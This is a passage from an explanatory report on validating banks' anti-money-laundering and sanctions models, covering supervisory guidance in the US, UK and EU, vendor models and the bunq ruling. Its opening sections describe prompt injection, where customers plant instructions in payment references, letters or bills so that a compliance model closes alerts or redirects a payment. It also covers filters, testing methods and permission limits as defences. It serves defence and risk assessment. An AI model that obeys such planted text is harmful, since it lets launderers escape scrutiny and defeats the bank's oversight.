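Customers write some of the text that these systems read, including payment references, letters and company documents. Prompt injection means adding text to this material so that the model follows it instead of the bank's instructions. This is possible because the model receives the instructions and the customer's material together as text and may not distinguish between them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) observes that compliance systems are especially exposed because their purpose is to process large amounts of untrusted material.

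Published attack success rates are high, but most come from other kinds of system. Zeng and colleagues describe an automated attack by Liu and colleagues that succeeded against commercial agents about 72% of the time on average. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites a large public competition in which all 13 leading models tested were vulnerable. A model can count as vulnerable after one successful attack in many attempts, so the competition result does not show how often a launderer would succeed.

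Filters can help against hidden instructions. In a simulated banking task in *AutoDojo* (2026), a bill contained a hidden instruction to redirect the payment. A filter called PIGuard scored each sentence and removed the suspicious part, which reduced the success rate of a fixed attack text to zero. But a filter that works against one wording may fail against others, so a bank should ask for results against attacks that adapt, which *AutoDojo* also generates.

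Honest customers have no reason to address instructions to a bank's software, so a compliance filter that finds such instructions should show an analyst the original text rather than simply delete them.

Keeping raw documents away from the model also reduces the risk. The system in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* first extracted separate fields, such as the customer's details, and passed only those to the model. The paper warns that a maliciously crafted field value can still reach the model. A program can reject anything in a date field that is not a date, but names and addresses are harder to restrict.

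Testers can measure the remaining risk by running each case in a copy of the system, with and without the inserted text. Suppose that, of 200 cases that deserve investigation, a model wrongly closes 10 without the text and 46 with it. The attack raises the rate of wrong closures from 5% to 23%. To create realistic attacks, a bank could follow the approach used for *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents. Compliance professionals and security researchers wrote its first attacks, language models produced variations, and security experts checked the results.

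Because no filter is certain to work, the harm from prompt injection also depends on what the system is allowed to do. In the running example, suppose that 40 of the 600 worthy customers with alerts try prompt injection and half of them succeed. If the system closes alerts by itself, the bank loses 20 worthy cases. If analysts must confirm each closure and catch 70% of the wrong ones, the bank loses six. If the system can only sort the queue, the bank loses none, but those 20 cases may wait longer and analysts still have to review all 5,000 alerts.

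A compromise is to let the system close an alert only when an ordinary program confirms a fact that the customer's writing cannot change. For a sanctions alert, that could be a verified date of birth that conflicts with every date on the list. The system should also have access to only one customer's file at a time, so that text in one file cannot affect another customer's case or make the system reveal that the bank has reported someone else.

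## What supervisors expect, and what a passed validation shows

A bank's board usually sees a validation report rather than the results of a trigger search or a below-the-line sample. In the report, someone other than the developers records whether the model is sound, performs as expected and suits its use. Supervisors may ask for the same report. Its contents depend partly on their rules, and the American rules changed in 2026.

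On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank supervisors issued joint guidance, known as SR 26-2. They are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives validation three parts:

| Part | What the validator does | In the running example |
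|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examines the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests | Asks why SARs serve as the label and why the branch code is a feature |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares the model's outputs with what happened in the real world | Finds that 600 of 5,000 alerts were worth investigating |
| Ongoing monitoring | Checks whether the model still performs as products, customers and markets change | Tracks precision, counts rejected payments and samples customers without alerts |

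Outcomes analysis suits credit models better than compliance models, because a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. In the running example, a validator who relied on the old rules' labels would report a recall of 92% instead of 60%. The guidance lets each bank choose a form of analysis that suits its objectives and data, so it does not require anyone to check cases below the threshold.

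The guidance also asks banks to consider models together. A model that generates alerts and a model that closes them may each pass validation even if together they miss more cases than the bank would accept. If both learned from the same analysts' decisions, they may also miss the same kinds of cases without either validation revealing it.

Models that help a bank meet legal requirements generally count as riskier than others and so deserve closer scrutiny. However, the guidance's definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance would probably not cover a fixed alert for cash deposits above €10,000, but it does cover a learned model that replaces the alert. That may discourage some banks from switching, although fixed scenarios were central to the failures at TD Bank and Coinbase.

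### What the 2026 guidance replaced and left out

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the documents that the new text replaced, mainly the guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on applying that guidance to anti-money laundering systems. The FDIC (2026) withdrew its own copy of that statement, which also covered sanctions compliance. Some commentary from 2026 still treats the 2011 text as current, so a bank should check which version its consultants are using.

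The new guidance has no section on compliance models. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also suit smaller banks that rely on many models or complex ones. It sets no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Under a footnote, however, they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance therefore does not protect a bank that skips a recommended test if its model then misses transactions that the law required it to report.

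Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving. A bank's ordinary risk management is supposed to cover them instead. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out the problems themselves. The regulators' position is easier to defend than that suggests, since detailed instructions written in April for language models might have been out of date by the autumn. But the excluded systems include those that now review alerts and draft SARs.

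The guidance also does not discuss attacks. It calls for validators to assess the quality and relevance of data, which would cover a mistaken label, but it does not mention poisoning or customers who change their behaviour to lower a score. The agencies were aware of the subject, however. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), an OCC report that spring listed data poisoning, cybersecurity threats and validation among the challenges of advanced AI.

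In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but it had probably not appeared by mid-November. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a digest by the law firm Steptoe, mentions the April guidance and a September framework from state supervisors in its summary of recent developments, but no such request. The FDIC did ask for comments on its examinations of banks' IT, but that was a separate request.

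### The OCC's framework for language models and agents

On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It sets out what examiners should consider when a bank uses generative or agentic AI, which the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator.

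The framework bases the strength of controls on the harm a system could do, not on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. In alert reviews, a system that closes alerts therefore needs stricter testing than one that summarises them, even if both run on the same language model. Steptoe adds that changing an agent's permissions can alter its risk without any change to the model. A bank that lets its drafting assistant start closing alerts should therefore validate it again.

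Steptoe reports that under this framework, a one-time validation may be insufficient when outputs vary between runs or a vendor changes the model. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists adversarial and red-team testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, among the evidence examiners may look for. It also lists transaction monitoring and sanctions screening among the areas where compliance needs attention.

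If a language model summarises the restaurant owner's alert, an examiner can refer to a document that mentions prompt injection. If an ordinary predictive model decides whether she draws an alert, the April guidance applies. That guidance does not cover attacks, even though the predictive model determines which customers are reviewed at all.

Neither document creates new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that departing from the framework is not by itself grounds for a formal supervisory finding, but that errors in how AI handles money-laundering alerts may still breach the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law.

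### Stricter and different rules elsewhere

New York requires more under Part 504 of its financial regulations, which has applied since 2017 to banks and some other firms the state supervises. These firms must test their monitoring systems from end to end, before and after launch, including data mapping, scenario logic, model validation and output. Each year the board or a senior officer must certify compliance. Unlike SR 26-2, the rule is binding and covers fixed scenarios. The required data-mapping tests are suited to finding faults that keep payments from reaching the monitoring system.

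The British counterpart to the American guidance is SS1/23, a supervisory statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. It took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Independent validation is one of its five principles. Under the statement, banks should also consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions, even if they do not count as models. Nigeria took a simpler approach in March 2026, requiring independent validation every year.

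European Union law spreads the subject over three regulations:

| Regulation | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025 | Yearly tests of IT systems that support critical or important functions; for selected firms, penetration tests at least every three years | Whether a working, secure system detects laundering |
| Anti-money laundering regulation, from July 2027 | Meaningful human involvement when an automated process leads a bank to refuse or drop a customer | How well the process must perform |
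| AI Act, adopted in 2024 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems | Most compliance models, because they are not on the high-risk list |

Article 15 of the AI Act, the last entry, names data poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors, so it fits the attacks on compliance models unusually well, but it applies only to high-risk systems. In the text adopted in 2024, Annex III lists assessments of a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. It does not list banks' monitoring for money laundering or their screening of names against sanctions lists. It also exempts biometric systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, which covers the usual comparison of a selfie with a passport.

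A bank can lose this freedom if it uses a customer's money-laundering score to help decide whether they can repay a loan. The system may then count as a creditworthiness assessment, in which case Article 15 would apply. Otherwise, a European bank that tests its monitoring model for poisoning or evasion does so because of its general duties or its own judgement.

### Yearly validation or timing by risk

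SR 26-2 lets each bank decide how often to validate its models. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but if the need is urgent, it may use the model before validation as long as it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they need not validate every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that examiners will not criticise a bank solely for how often it validates if that frequency suits the bank's risks.

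The best argument for flexible timing is that good validators are scarce. Suppose a bank has 40 models and four validators who each work 44 weeks a year, or 176 weeks in total. If they validate every model every year, each model gets 4.4 weeks. If they validate the ten most important models yearly and the other 30 every three years, they do 20 validations a year and can spend 8.8 weeks on each. The extra month might leave time for a proper sample from below the threshold. A yearly validation can also come too late, for example when a vendor changes a language model in February and the next validation is in December.

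The advantage of a fixed date is that nobody needs to notice a problem first. Risk-based timing depends on signals such as falling precision, but precision doesn't change when new launderers draw no alerts. A bank also has reasons to postpone a validation that may produce bad news, and under risk-based timing it can nearly always argue that its risks don't justify one yet. With a yearly deadline, outsiders can easily check whether the bank has complied.

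*The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, suggests a third approach for complex AI, in which risk managers and supervisors would rely more on continuous monitoring, audits and automatic shut-offs, and less on anticipating every problem before launch. This makes sense for a language model that invents transactions, because someone can compare its drafts with the records. It works badly for money launderers the system misses, because monitoring the alerts will not find them.

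For transaction monitoring, a sensible compromise is to set a maximum interval between validations, perhaps a year for a model that covers all customers, and to validate sooner if the model is retrained, a product is added or a data feed changes. The yearly validation need not repeat everything. If the design has not changed, validators can spend most of their time on new samples of customers without alerts.

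### In-house or outside validators

Under the American guidance, a review is judged by its rigour and does not have to come from a separate validation department or an outside firm. The guidance calls for reviewers with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. If an independent validator cannot stop a launch, even an excellent report may be ignored.

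In-house validators know things that an outside validator may not discover in six weeks, for example that one branch's analysts escalate three times as many alerts as their colleagues. They can usually work more freely with customer files and suspicious activity reports, and they are still at the bank when the model changes. But they may share a manager with the developers or hope to join the developers' team. They are also likely to accept the bank's usual practices, including its definition of a good label.

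Outside validators' careers do not depend on the bank, and they may have seen the same fault elsewhere. Supervisors sometimes require them, as in the settlement under which an independent party must test Wise's transaction data every quarter. But the bank normally chooses and pays the firm, which would like to be hired again. SR 26-2 tells banks to oversee outside work properly and fit it into their wider risk management, so a bank that hires a consultant still needs people who can judge the consultant's report.

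There is not enough evidence to settle this dispute in general. A single bank can gather some evidence of its own by planting faults in a copy of the model, such as a field that staff fill in only during an investigation, and seeing which faults each team finds. It can also look at how often past validations led to a change. If a team has passed 60 models in a row without conditions, the bank should probably check the team's work before concluding that the models are unusually good.

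Under the guidance, internal auditors examine whether the bank's process for validating models is rigorous and effective. They do not usually repeat the validation themselves.

### Vendor models the bank cannot see into

Many banks buy their compliance models, and the vendor may refuse to reveal the code, the training data or the method. SR 26-2 describes this as a common difficulty, but the bank, or someone it hires, should still understand the model's design, data and performance, then monitor its results. If the bank has the model adapted to its own business, the validation should cover those changes too.

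Vendors have a reasonable case for keeping their code secret. It is their product, and distributing it widely would help people evade the model. A vendor can also spread the cost of one thorough validation over dozens of clients, while a bank on its own might afford only a shallow one. A bank can do many of the most useful tests without the code, such as running its own closed cases through the model, changing one input at a time, and investigating a sample of customers the model did not flag.

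Those tests are necessary because a vendor's figures can be accurate for its typical client and still wrong for a particular bank. Suppose a model finds 95% of worthy cash cases and 25% of other worthy cases. At the vendor's typical client, 80% of worthy cases involve cash, so recall is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 25% = 81%. At the bank in the running example, only half of worthy cases involve cash, so recall is 60%. The vendor's validation did not reveal this lower recall because it used the typical client's mix of cases.

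The bank does need access to find some faults. Without the training data, it can't check whether any customer appears in both the training and test sets, and it has little chance of finding a backdoor. It may not know who built the model. Greenberg Traurig notes that many vendors build on AI from another company with which the bank has no contract, and that the OCC still holds the bank accountable. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a law firm's warning that an existing vendor can switch to another model or add agents under a contract written before it offered either.

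A bank that cannot get the vendor's code can ask for contract terms such as notice of changes, time to test a new version before it goes live, and access to the vendor's records for an independent expert bound to secrecy. A small bank has little power to insist on these terms, so there is a case for several of the vendor's clients to commission one examination together and add their own tests on local data.

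American supervisors may soon give banks more discretion over how they check suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a proposal, open for comment until 16 November 2026, to replace their 2023 guidance on suppliers. The agencies say that banks often read the 2023 guidance as prescriptive and applied heavy oversight to every supplier. The new text would let banks match their checks to the risk and accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. This is sensible for an office cleaning contract, but a bank that accepts some risk from a monitoring model should be able to say roughly how many missed cases it is accepting.

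### Between the validators and the security team

Banks commonly have model validators test reliability and cyber specialists test security, and supervisors' documents divide the work in much the same way. SR 26-2 covers validation without mentioning attacks, while the FDIC's examiners look at cyber risks in separate IT examinations. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes possible changes to those examinations, covering topics such as software patches, ransomware and the response to AI threats. The topics it lists do not include whether a detection model still works when customers adapt to it.

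The division is reasonable up to a point. Few people can both estimate recall from a stratified sample and break into a server. But some attacks on compliance models involve no break-in and leave the ordinary performance figures intact, so each team can do its own job properly and miss them:

| What happens | What the validator sees | What the security team sees |
|---|---|---|
| A customer overstates the firm's turnover so that large cash deposits look normal | A feature that predicts SARs well | An applicant who filled in the form |
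| A bribed analyst closes cases with false explanations | Labels that match the case files | An authorised user doing routine work |
| Launderers redirect transfers after the bank closes some of their accounts | Good results on last year's payments | No intrusion |
| A vendor's update makes a language model easier to mislead | A pass for the previous version | Software from an approved supplier |

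In the running example, evasion could reduce recall from 60% to 45%. The validation report gives the 60% figure, and the penetration test reports that nobody stole the model. The board will never see the 45% figure unless someone is assigned to calculate it.

The security team and the validators should write one threat model together for each important system and assign each attack in it to a named person. This is better than giving all the work to one team, which might do the half it knows and neglect the rest. The security team can say what an outsider, an analyst or a supplier could change, and the validators can measure how much each change would harm detection. The validation report should list the attacks nobody tested and explain why. The investigators who handle alerts should also take part, because they know best what launderers do when a bank starts closing their accounts.

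### What bunq's court victory settled

The best-known legal dispute over modern methods in anti-money laundering checks was between the Dutch online bank bunq and the Dutch central bank. The central bank had objected to how bunq assessed its customers, including its use of data analysis instead of the standard questions other banks asked each new customer. In October 2022 the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal largely sided with bunq. The law sets a result that banks must achieve but leaves them considerable freedom in how to achieve it, and the central bank had not shown that bunq's method of establishing the purpose of an account fell short. The tribunal agreed with the central bank on some other points, including checks on where certain politically exposed customers got their money.

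The case is good authority that a supervisor cannot reject a method merely because it is unusual, though people often cite it more broadly as approval for using AI against money laundering. The tribunal had to decide whether the central bank had proved a breach of the law. It did not measure how many launderers bunq's systems missed, and no party had to show that the systems would withstand customers who tried to deceive them.

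In 2025 the central bank fined bunq €2.6 million over how it had followed up signs of possible money laundering in 2021 and 2022. The fine is consistent with the earlier decision, because a bank may be free to choose its detection method and still fail to investigate properly what the method finds. A model validation that stops at the alert does not show whether the bank will file a report, because that also depends on analysts, deadlines and staffing.

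A pass from a validator can support stronger conclusions than a court ruling of this kind, because the validator can examine the data and run tests. It is good evidence that, on a certain date, a particular version of the model had a defensible design and met stated limits on the data and labels available. The pass applies only to the use the validator examined. If validators approved a model for sorting the queue, the bank needs a new validation before it uses the same scores to close alerts.

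SR 26-2 warns that material risk can remain after a rigorous validation. The report to the board should therefore state the result specifically enough that someone could later prove it wrong. For the bank in the running example, the validators might write that 12% of alerts were worth investigating, that recall, estimated using a sample of customers without alerts, was 63% but could be as low as 33%, and that known ways of evading the model could make it miss a quarter of the cases it now catches. They might add that nobody has tested the labels for tampering, and that the approval ends with the next retraining or after 12 months, whichever comes first.
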